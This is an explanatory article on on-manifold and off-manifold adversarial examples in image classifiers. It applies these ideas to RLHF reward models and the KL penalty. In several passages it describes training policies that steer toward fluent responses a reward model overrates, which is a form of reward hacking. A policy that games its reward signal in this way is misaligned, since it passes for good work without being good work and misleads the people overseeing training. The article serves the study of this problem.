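# On-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples, and what a policy with fluent outputs can reach

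## What does it mean for an adversarial example to lie on or off the data manifold?

An adversarial example is an input found by searching for one that a machine-learning model gets wrong even though the correct answer is clear. The best-known cases come from image classification. A program takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and adjusts the pixel values, by amounts too small for a person to notice, until the label changes. Researchers first reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, and it persists. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that human vision is still far harder to fool than any network, despite more than ten years of attempts to close the gap.

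One family of explanations for adversarial examples starts from where they lie among all possible images. A scanned handwritten digit of 28 by 28 grey pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a 784-dimensional space. Nearly all points in that space look like static, and 784 random brightness values almost never form a 7. Handwritten digits occupy a very thin part of the space because handwriting varies in only a few ways, such as slant, stroke width and the length of a tail.

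This thin part is the data manifold, the low-dimensional set on or near which natural data are assumed to lie within the space of all possible inputs. In geometry, a manifold is a smooth object, such as a curve or a curved surface, in a larger space. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) distinguishes a manifold's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates that describe a position on it, from its ambient dimension, the number that describe a position in the surrounding space. The surface of a cylinder has intrinsic dimension two and ambient dimension three. For small colour pictures with 3,072 pixel values, Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one class, such as cats, have an intrinsic dimension of roughly 10 or 20, depending on the estimation method.

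The idea that natural data have this shape is a hypothesis. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls it controversial for images but lists the evidence for it: random pixels hardly ever make a meaningful picture, and every natural image has close neighbours that can be reached by slightly changing its contrast or brightness.

### Two ways to spoil an 8

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses images of handwritten characters in which certain background pixels always have the same value. If an attack adds faint specks to those pixels of an 8 and the network stops recognising it, the altered image is off-manifold because it has probability zero under the data distribution. A different attack shortens the tail of the 8. A person would still read both altered images as an 8, but the second is on-manifold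 because some people write their 8s that way.

Their formal definition covers the shortened tail. Let f be the classifier, x an image with correct label y, and p the data distribution, meaning the probabilities with which images and labels occur together in nature. An on-manifold adversarial example for x is an altered version x̃ such that

f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

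In words, the network misclassifies x̃ even though the original label is still the most probable one for x̃ under the data distribution. Stutz and colleagues keep x̃ on the manifold by changing a few underlying variables, from which a generator redraws the character, instead of changing the pixels directly.

The second condition is needed because a search along the manifold can change what the image shows. A search that starts from a 5 and gradually alters its strokes can end at a valid 6. A network that then answers "6" is right, so counting its answer as an error would be wrong.

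Attacks on pixels usually rely on a cruder safeguard, a cap on the size of the change, but a change within the cap can still alter what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also altered digits under a standard cap of 0.3 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and asked people to label the results. An automated procedure changed the human label in 21% of cases, and manual editing did so in 26%. With the cap at 0.4, manual editing succeeded in 88% of cases. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label for 87% of test digits under any change within the 0.4 cap. It agreed with people on only 12% of the manually edited digits, because it kept the original label after the digit had changed.

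Tramèr and colleagues state the condition in terms of a labelling oracle, an idealised human judge who gives any image its true label or rejects it as impossible to label. This version covers more images than the one in terms of p, because off the manifold the correct label has to come from a judge. The speckled 8 has probability zero under the data distribution, so its conditional label probabilities are undefined and it has no most probable label, but a person can label it easily.

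Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that nobody knows the true data manifold of real images. Experiments either approximate it with a generative model or use artificial data whose manifold is known. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) used artificial data points that lie on spheres, so an attack that keeps the distance from the centre constant stays on the manifold and does not change the correct class. Such attacks still found errors. Stutz and colleagues report both on-manifold and off-manifold errors for handwritten characters.

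### Reward models, policies and the KL penalty

The same distinction matters for language models because of how developers train them to give answers that people like. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every whole text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes a training procedure that later work has largely kept. Human labellers pick the best of several responses to a prompt x. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response y a numerical score r(x, y).

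In the version of Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers compare two responses at a time, and training fits the scores so that

probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only differences between scores carry meaning. A lead of one point corresponds to a predicted preference of about 73%.

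The reward model then takes the labellers' place. The language model under training is called the policy, written π, and one can think of it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It starts as a copy of a fixed model ρ, the base model (also called the reference policy). Stiennon and colleagues used a model that had already learned from human-written summaries. Training adjusts π to maximise

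E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖ρ),

where the first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over those same responses, in units called nats. It is zero while the policy equals the base model and grows as the policy favours responses that the base model would seldom give. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

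*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives the objective in this form and justifies the penalty on the grounds that, without it, optimisation can exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, adds that the trained policy can never produce a response to which the base model gives probability exactly zero. This limit rarely applies in practice, because a standard language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. The penalty therefore only discourages unlikely responses, and a high enough score from the reward model can outweigh it.

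### When a high score is an error

For a reward model, the counterpart of a misread digit is a response that it scores well above what an informed human judge would give. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack as successful if the reward model ranks response y₁ above y₂ while a "gold" standard, which stands in for human values, ranks them the other way round. Near-identical responses can meet this definition by luck, so the paper adds a stricter test for experiments that use a second reward model as the gold standard. In that test, y₁ must score above the average response of the starting model, while its gold score must fall more than 1.96 standard deviations below that model's average.

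The label condition of Stutz and colleagues also applies here, and it matters more because the purpose of the training is to find responses that score higher than the base model's usual ones. Many of these responses score higher because they are better, just as the 5 that had become a 6 was correctly labeled a 6. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a response is adversarial, and we also need the judge's verdict.

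People agree less when judging text than when judging digits. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four responses themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on the sentiment of a passage and 46% on summaries. Their summarising models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers liked the results, perhaps because checking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy. A reward model that scores copying highly predicts those labellers correctly but may still misjudge the summary. This is why the judge must be *informed*, with the time and knowledge to check, and the score must be *well above* the verdict. Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their labellers closely and reached 77% agreement with researchers on pairwise comparisons, so part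 of the noise can be removed, but a small gap between score and verdict is still weak evidence that the reward model is wrong.

### What "on the manifold" can mean for text

Text has no pixels that can be changed slightly, and it is doubtful that text forms a manifold. A language model represents each token as a vector, and *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested whether these vectors form a manifold in four open models. They did not in any of the four, because the local dimension varies too much from token to token. Applied to text, "manifold" is a metaphor for the range of things that natural data could be.

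A definition of the manifold based on probability still works without geometry. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) uses one for image generators that work by adding and removing noise. Because the noise gives every possible image some probability, the paper counts a point as on the manifold only if its probability density exceeds a threshold. One can do the same with strings of text, but only after choosing the distribution that supplies the probabilities. Discussions of reward models use at least three standards, often without separating them: whether a person could have written the text, whether the base model gives it a fairly high probability, and whether it resembles the responses in the reward model's training data.

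The base model's probabilities differ from human writing on repetitive text. A language model that has produced the same sentence several times tends to give another repeat a high probability, and *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that such loops get high probability although people do not write them. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), 43% of the word sequences checked were repeats when a model of that time always chose the most probable next token, compared with 0.5% in human text. Newer models still repeat themselves, but less. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), which let models write without a set topic, found degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs, ranging from 1.9% for the DeepSeek family to 10.3% for Qwen.

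Human writing is on average less probable than the text to which a model gives the highest probability, since people avoid stating the obvious. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that good text carries about as much information as an average draw from the distribution of natural language. The single most probable string may therefore be a poor example of language, so "probable under the base model" is best understood as typical of the model's samples.

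*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example of fluent text that a base model produced by ordinary sampling but that was unlike the reward model's training data. The paper uses best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. One response to a mathematics problem was long, readable and step-by-step, but it reached a wrong answer in the wrong format. The reward model placed it at the 99.8th percentile of all scored responses. A separate detector marked it as unlike the reward model's training data, probably because of the format. No additional training had steered the base model toward such a response. The paper chose this one example to illustrate its method, but one is enough to show that this can happen.

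Training data can also contain text that no person would write. Bukharin and colleagues found that well-regarded reward models gave high scores to responses without any punctuation, or with random text in the middle. They added about a thousand of their adversarial responses to the training data as examples of what to reject, so such oddities are within the retrained model's training distribution. A sonnet is human writing, but it would be far from the training data of a reward model trained only on summaries of Reddit posts. Some strings fail all three standards. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, high-scoring gibberish made by scrambling a language model's tokens.

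Of these standards, the KL penalty acts only on probability under the base model. But it is usually justified as a way to stop the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on, as Stiennon and colleagues write. How well it does this depends on where the training responses came from. In the simplest version of Ziegler and colleagues' procedure, they were all samples from the base model, so the two standards nearly coincide. Stiennon and colleagues also collected responses from later policies, other baselines and human authors. Even in the simplest version, the sample is limited to some 5,000 comparisons for the style tasks and 60,000 for summaries. It will cover the base model's common responses well but include few of its rarer ones, and training can move the policy towards those rarer responses if they score highly.

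From here on, a fluent output is one that reads as ordinary language and has a fairly high probability under the base model. It may or may not resemble the reward model's training data. The central question is whether exploitable errors are rarer among fluent outputs or only different in kind. If reward models fail mostly on strings that nobody would write, a penalty that keeps the policy's outputs fluent removes most of the exploitable errors. If they fail about as often on fluent text, but in other ways, the penalty changes which errors training finds and does little to reduce their number. Random sampling can also understate the problem, because a training process that follows the score may easily reach an error that appears only once in a million samples.

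## Do adversarial images leave the manifold, and do others stay on it?

Nobody can list all fluent text and count a reward model's errors in it, but researchers can get closer to the corresponding measurement with images. They can build a data set whose manifold they know exactly, attack a classifier with and without restricting the attack to that manifold, and compare the results. Stutz and colleagues did this with a data set called FONTS.

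They took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them to make about 1.1 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. A program draws each image from its letter, its typeface and six numbers (two each for shift and shear, one each for scale and rotation). The manifold is the set of images this program can draw. They then repeated the experiments on three ordinary data sets, for which they had to approximate the manifold: EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CelebA (faces, which the classifier sorts into male and female).

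### Where ordinary attacks go

The ordinary attack starts from an image x with label y and looks for the small change δ that makes the classifier f as wrong as possible:

max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changing by more than 0.3.

Training minimises the loss L, which is large when f gives the correct label a low probability. The attack takes up to 40 steps in the direction that increases L, without regard to the manifold, and stops as soon as the predicted label changes.

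Stutz and colleagues measured how far each adversarial image x̃ lies from the manifold by searching for the closest image that the drawing program could produce with the same letter and typeface. The distance was clearly above zero, whereas an image on the manifold would have a distance of zero. The closest drawable image was almost always the original x, so the distance from x̃ to the manifold was about as large as the change δ. This can only happen if the attack leaves the manifold almost at a right angle. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around x by a flat surface through x and 50 neighbouring images and found the same pattern.

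The right angle is not very informative, because a random direction in 784 dimensions is already almost perpendicular to any small set of directions. On average, less than 1% (6/784) of its squared length falls along the six directions in which a FONTS letter can move, and about 6% falls along the 50 directions of the EMNIST approximation. The test shows that ordinary adversarial images are off-manifold, but an attack that is not biased toward leaving the manifold would produce much the same distances.

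Their supplement gives a reason to expect more than chance. Suppose that training has made the expected loss g the same, close to zero, everywhere on the manifold near x. For any nearby manifold point x′ the mean value theorem then gives

0 = g(x′) − g(x) = ⟨∇g(u), x′ − x⟩,

where u is a point on the straight line between x and x′. As x′ approaches x, the difference x′ − x turns into a direction along the manifold and ∇g(u) turns into ∇g(x). The gradient ∇g(x), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is therefore perpendicular to every direction along the manifold, and an attack that follows it leaves the manifold at once. In plain terms, a well-trained classifier has few errors left on the manifold, so the quickest way to an error leads off it. The premise can only be roughly true, however. If the loss were really constant and low on the manifold around every image, there would be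 no errors there to find.

### Errors on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues did find errors there. Their on-manifold attack uses two networks, an encoder that turns an image into a short list of numbers z (its latent code) and a decoder, dec, that draws an image from such a code. The search then runs over changes ζ to the code:

max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3.

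The search considers only images that the decoder can draw. On FONTS, the drawing program itself is the decoder. For the other data sets, each class has its own trained encoder and decoder, so that a search starting from an 8 would consider only 8s. The resulting changes make visual sense, such as a missing collar on a pullover or bolder strokes in a letter, whereas the ordinary attack's changes look like noise. The changes that make visual sense were also significantly harder to find.

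Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, five for each size, and attacked them all. The most important result is that with more training data, the classifiers made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the ordinary attack's success rate hardly changed. In one type of network, that rate stayed close to 100% whatever the test error. The same contrast appeared with other network designs and other attacks, although it was weaker when the attacker had no access to the classifier.

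They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set, and searching finds it sooner than random sampling would. If this carries over to reward models, their errors on fluent text are ordinary mistakes that more and better preference data should reduce, while their errors on gibberish could remain however much of that data is added. Even then, a good reward model would not necessarily be safe from search, as the experiments with concentric spheres show.

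Adversarial training gives a further check. A program attacks the classifier throughout training and adds the adversarial images, correctly labeled, to the training data. When Stutz and colleagues used on-manifold examples from FONTS, accuracy on ordinary test images rose, and it rose most when there were few training images. With ordinary adversarial examples, the classifier needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training, because it had to learn to ignore noise patterns as well as to read letters.

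The benefit of on-manifold training depended on how well the decoder matched real data. It was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned decoders were poorer. On CelebA, most on-manifold examples did not look realistic. With a single decoder for all classes, the search often turned one character into another, and training on these wrongly labelled images slightly lowered accuracy. So outside FONTS, some of the "on-manifold" errors are on unrealistic images.

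### Protection against one kind does not carry over

Xiao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on larger images and tested whether a defence against one attack helps against the other. Their pixel attack is the ordinary one, and their latent attack changes the code of a generative model that is given the image's label. They tested four classifiers on each data set: one with standard training, one trained on pixel attacks, one trained on latent attacks and one trained on both. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet larger photographs in a thousand classes. The figures are percentages of images that the classifier still labels correctly.

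| Data set | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| MNIST | Pixel | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| MNIST | Latent | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| MNIST | Both | 98.45 | 95.70 | 96.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.21 | 49.77 | 28.54 |
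| ImageNet | Standard | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet | Pixel | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| ImageNet | Latent | 78.10 | 0.03 | 27.53 |
| ImageNet | Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

On CIFAR-10, pixel training raised accuracy under the pixel attack from about 5% to 50%, but it raised accuracy under the latent attack only from about 3% to 9%. Latent training raised accuracy under the latent attack to 27% and left the classifier slightly worse than an undefended one under the pixel attack. The other two data sets show the same pattern. Training on both attacks gave most of the protection of each, so a developer can combine the two defences, but needs both to resist both attacks.

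A simplified model explains why. Xiao and colleagues assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, long in some directions and thin in others. The manifold corresponds to the long directions. The classifier learns the cloud's variance λ in every direction. A small step in a thin direction makes a point look very unlikely, so an attack with a fixed budget of pixel change puts its effort there, and training against it teaches the classifier to expect more spread in the thin directions. In their solution the learned variance is the true one multiplied by

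1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

where L is larger when the attack's budget is smaller. For a thin direction with Lλ = 2, the factor is about 1.87. For a long direction with Lλ = 100, it is 1.02, so pixel training changes almost nothing along the manifold. When the data lie exactly on a manifold, latent training multiplies the variance by the same factor in every direction along it and does nothing for directions off it. Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agreed: latent training enlarged the largest variances and pixel training the smallest.

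### Are on-manifold attacks stronger?

Xiao and colleagues also claim that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. Their figures for the standard classifier support this only on CIFAR-10, where the latent attack reduces accuracy to 3.41% and the pixel attack to 5.39%. On MNIST, the pixel attack lowers accuracy almost seven percentage points further than the latent attack, and on ImageNet both reduce accuracy to nearly zero. For classifiers trained against one of the attacks, the other attack is always stronger.

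A deeper problem with the comparison is that the two attacks have budgets in different units, with no way to convert between them. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, while the latent attack can move the code by up to 0.1. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budget by the quality of the images it produced, and they note that these images can be far from the originals in pixels. A larger latent budget would have made the latent attack look even stronger. Some of the latent attack's effect may also come from merely regenerating the image, since a generative model rarely reproduces its input exactly.

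In a second experiment, they avoided the mismatch of units by measuring every change in pixels and restricting its direction, either to the directions in which CIFAR-10 images of the same class vary most or to those in which they vary least. With 500 directions of each sort and the same cap on size, the standard classifier kept 12% accuracy when changes followed the most variable directions and 22% when they followed the least variable ones. An attack free to use all 3,072 directions left 5%. These results are better evidence that natural-looking directions contain plenty of errors. But 500 directions are many more than the 10 or 20 dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for one class of such images, so a change along those directions can easily leave the manifold.

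For an adversarially trained classifier, Xiao and colleagues report 58.74% and 66.43% accuracy under attacks restricted to 1,000 directions, and they again conclude that attacks along the variable directions do more damage. But they report 73.22% accuracy for the same classifier under an unrestricted attack. An attack that can use every direction should do at least as much damage as a restricted one with the same cap, so these figures probably come from attacks with different caps.

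It is therefore safer to conclude that errors on and off the manifold are both common in undefended classifiers than to say which kind is more common. Even if a policy that can only write fluent text could reach none of the off-manifold errors, the image results give no reason to expect that few errors would remain within its reach.

### A defence that keeps every input on the manifold

If ordinary adversarial images lie off the manifold, an obvious defence is to move every input back onto it before classifying it. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built this defence from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator G learns to turn short codes into images resembling the training data. The set of all images that G can draw is its range. Given an input x, the defence looks for the code z that minimises

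‖G(z) − x‖²,

using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. The classifier then receives the redrawn image G(z) and never sees x itself. A 7 with adversarial specks should come back as a clean 7, because the generator has not learned to draw specks.

In their tests on MNIST, three standard attacks, made with full knowledge of the classifier and the defence, reduced the accuracy of four undefended classifiers to between 2% and 33%. With the defence, accuracy was between 92% and 99%. Samangouei and colleagues also proposed using the distance between x and its redrawn version to detect attacks, since a tampered image should lie further from the generator's range than a clean one. But when the search for z ran for too many steps, accuracy under attack fell again because the redrawn image began to reproduce some of the adversarial noise, so the generator could evidently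 draw more than clean digits.

A related defence, PixelDefend, replaced each input with the most probable image it could find nearby, on the theory that adversarial examples mostly have low probability. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but they had not tested an attack on the whole system because its gradients were hard to compute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used approximate gradients instead and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra protection. The same approach reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy only to 55%, so it remained unclear whether Defense-GAN's projection gave real protection.

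In a later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues settled this by searching inside the generator's range. For each test digit x, they looked for a code z whose image G(z) was very close to x in pixels but received the wrong label. Projection returns such an image almost unchanged, and the alarm doesn't detect it because its distance from the range is zero. The projection step is slightly random, so they added small random disturbances during the search and kept images that stayed misclassified on average. Accuracy fell to 3% with the settings and the cap on pixel change that had previously left it at 55%, and to 5% with Defense-GAN's original settings.

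This is the closest parallel in the image literature to keeping a policy's outputs fluent. The classifier corresponds to the reward model, and the generator's range corresponds to the text the base model would plausibly write. Projection works against a search that ignores the generator, because most of what the search finds lies outside the range. But a policy in training writes every candidate response itself, and training shifts it towards the ones that score highly. That is a search within the range, so the 3% is a better guide to what can go wrong than the 92% to 99%.

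The parallel is loose in two respects. Jalal and colleagues could compute exactly how each change in the code would affect the classifier, and they solved a separate problem for every image. A policy's search is harder because it usually learns only from the scores of the responses it samples, and it has to learn behavior that scores well across many prompts. But its search is also easier because it can choose any response to the prompt, whereas theirs had to stay within a tiny distance of a given digit. The 3% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a reward model will fail.

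It is also unclear how natural the errors inside a generator's range are. Jalal and colleagues stress that an image in the range is not guaranteed to be real or close to a real one. On CelebA, they searched for pairs of nearly identical generated faces that a classifier would label differently. Among the pairs close enough to count, 57% received different labels. But the faces often combined features of both sexes and differed in small, meaningful details such as facial hair, so the correct label for some of them may have been unclear. None of these pairs fooled the complete system, which Jalal and colleagues attribute to imperfections in the projection step.

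Jalal and colleagues also used the same search to train a better classifier. They alternated ordinary adversarial training on MNIST with short rounds of training on pairs from the generator's range. Accuracy under a pixel attack on real test digits rose from about 90% to 96%, and under a larger attack from 76% to 95%. This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that latent training gave no protection against pixel attacks, because Jalal and colleagues added the generated pairs to pixel training instead of replacing it. They also found that training on too many generated pairs made the classifier fit the generator's quirks, and its accuracy on real digits could fall to chance.

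### On-manifold attacks since 2025

Better image generators have since made these searches more realistic. Many attacks now use diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) credits DiffAttack as the first to do so, by changing the latent code instead of the pixels. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) simplifies this by directly optimising the latent code of a diffusion model's ready-made encoder and decoder, without training a new generator or running the full denoising process.

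*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) attacks software that draws a road map from a car's cameras. The attack finds the latent code of a real driving scene and searches nearby codes for scenes that make the software's map as wrong as possible. It holds the road layout fixed, so the correct map stays the same, and steers the search towards changes that could occur in reality, such as shadows and variations in the road surface. Fixing the layout meets the label condition more convincingly than capping pixel change does, because the attacker directly controls what determines the correct map.

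An attacker confined to a generator's range can search at most k dimensions if the generator's codes have k entries, however many pixels the image has. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds the difference between two generated images to the original photograph, which allows up to 2k dimensions but may take the result outside the generator's range. A good generator also does not guarantee that people will accept the image as real. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on human annotators, began with the hypothesis that attacks built on diffusion models would outperform those that alter colours, and describes that hypothesis as naive.

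Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, use the manifold to help attacks transfer between networks. Their attacker cannot inspect the target network, so they develop the attack on a substitute and hope the target will make the same mistake. The paper argues that ordinary attacks drift off the manifold into regions where each network makes its own errors, while different networks tend to agree more closely near natural images. Its method passes each trial image through an "anchoring" step, meant to remove off-manifold noise, before the substitute evaluates it. Averaged over 16 combinations of existing attacks and 12 target networks, the success rate rose from 22.52% to 39.28%.

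Anchoring accounts for only part of this gain, because the method also learns a better starting point for the attack. For the simplest of the existing attacks, anchoring alone raised the success rate from 15.24% to 20.21%, the starting point alone raised it to 20.04%, and the two together raised it to 28.59%. The default anchoring step only resizes the image, which blurs fine detail. Replacing this step with some diffusion models added another four or five points. The final adversarial image does not pass through the anchoring step, so it may still lie off the manifold. The experiment does show that errors which survive the loss of fine pixel detail are more likely to be shared between networks.

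Some experiments use a second reward model as the gold standard. If networks share more of their errors on natural-looking inputs, the second model would detect overrated gibberish more reliably than overrated fluent responses, because it would be more likely to overrate the fluent responses too. These experiments would then undercount the errors that a fluent policy is most likely to find, though this extends a result about images to text.

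## Why can a very accurate model still have errors close to almost every input?

If on-manifold errors are ordinary mistakes, as Stutz and colleagues concluded, then a more accurate model has fewer of them, but the remaining errors may still be easy to reach. In a space with many dimensions, a set of errors can be too small for random tests to hit but still lie close to nearly every input the model gets right. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this on artificial data and proved a theorem that explains it.

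### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The data are points on two spheres that share a centre, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each point is a list of 500 numbers, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on. The correct answer depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so a rule that compares this distance with 1.15 never makes a mistake.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors on the data manifold. They started from a random point on one of the spheres, took a small step in the direction that most increased the network's loss, and rescaled the new point to the original length, which put it back on the same sphere. They repeated this up to 1,000 times, stopping at the first error.

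The search did find errors, and on the inner sphere they were on average only 0.18 from the starting point. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore much closer to an error than to any other point in a large sample.

Plots of flat slices through the space show how both results can hold. In a random slice, the network's boundary between the classes was close to the ideal circle. In a slice chosen to pass through two of the worst errors, the network assigned the outer sphere's entire circle to the inner sphere. Such slices are so rare that none of 20 million random points landed on the errors in them.

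### Why rare errors have to be close

Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, p its accuracy there (at least one half), and d(E) the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point in E. Gilmer and colleagues proved that every classifier with some errors satisfies

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n),

where n is the number of dimensions and O means "up to a constant factor". Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. It is 2.33 for an accuracy of 99% and 4.75 for one error in a million.

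The proof starts with the arrangement of a fixed amount of error that is farthest, on average, from points on the sphere. This is a spherical cap, a round patch centred on a pole like the ice around the North Pole. An upper limit on the average distance to the cap therefore holds for every classifier with the same amount of error.

The next step is to find where the edge of the cap lies. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. In 500 dimensions that is 0.045. Measured along the axis through the poles, nearly all points are therefore very close to the equator, and their heights above or below it follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.045. A cap that holds one millionth of the sphere begins 4.75 standard deviations up, at a height of

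4.75/√500 = 4.75/22.4 ≈ 0.21.

An average point sits near the equator, so it is only about 0.21 from the cap.

Making errors rarer helps very little. With one error in a hundred, the same calculation gives a distance of 0.10. With one in a billion, an error rate ten million times lower, it gives 0.27, which is less than three times as far.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, with three designs and five sizes of training set, and measured the error rate and the average distance from an input to the nearest error at several stages of training. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the largest possible for any classifier with that error rate. On this data set, rearranging the same number of errors would not have increased the distance much.

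### What random tests miss

A simpler network in the same study makes it possible to see where the errors come from. After a rotation of the axes, it computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It is perfect if and only if every weight lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Trained on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, although 325 of its 500 weights were outside that range.

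At a random point, the squared coordinates are all small, and weights that are too high cancel out weights that are too low. A search can undo the cancellation by concentrating the point's length in the coordinates with bad weights. In the extreme case, if α₁ is above 1, the network misclassifies the point on the inner sphere with z₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, because the sum there is above 1.

Gilmer and colleagues estimate this network's error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. A program testing a thousand random points a second would need around three billion years to find one error, but by the cap calculation, an average point is still within about 0.4 of an error. The error rate can therefore be practically zero under random sampling and close to 100% under directed search.

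Ordinary training does not reliably close this gap, because it minimises the average loss. When Gilmer and colleagues started the same kind of network from weights that were all correct and kept training it, the average loss fell further, but the worst-case loss rose. After 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

A classifier can also ignore part of its input and still do well on random tests. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies a rule for the two spheres that classifies points by length but leaves 10 of the 500 coordinates out of the calculation. The rule scores nearly 100% on test data. Yet an attacker can move any point along the outer sphere, shifting enough of its length into the ignored coordinates that the rule classifies it as an inner point.

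The same gap appears when the comparison is between random and worst-case changes to a single input. Suppose that a change does harm only by moving the input in one particular direction. The worst change of size ε moves it by the full ε. For changes drawn at random from a ball of radius ε in d dimensions, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives that all but a small share ρ move it by less than about

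(ε/√d) · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ).

With d = 500 and ρ equal to one in a million, that is 0.21ε, the same number as in the cap calculation. In that paper's setting, protecting a model against all but a share ρ of changes barely reduces accuracy when d is large, whereas protecting it against every change reduces accuracy noticeably. A developer can therefore make a model safe against nearly all random changes and still leave it vulnerable to the worst one.

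### Where the sphere argument stops

The argument depends on a high number of dimensions. With fewer than 100, the search found no errors in the fully trained networks, though some may have existed. With 100, the average distance levelled off at about 0.7. The theorem also requires the classifier to make some errors. Given unlimited training data, the weighted-sum network learned weights that were all correct and made no errors.

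Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, later showed how to learn a provably robust classifier for the same spheres. Their method links any two training points less than a threshold distance apart. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart and two on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a threshold of about 1.49 links the inner points and leaves the outer points isolated. The method assigns a new point to the inner sphere if it joins the linked group.

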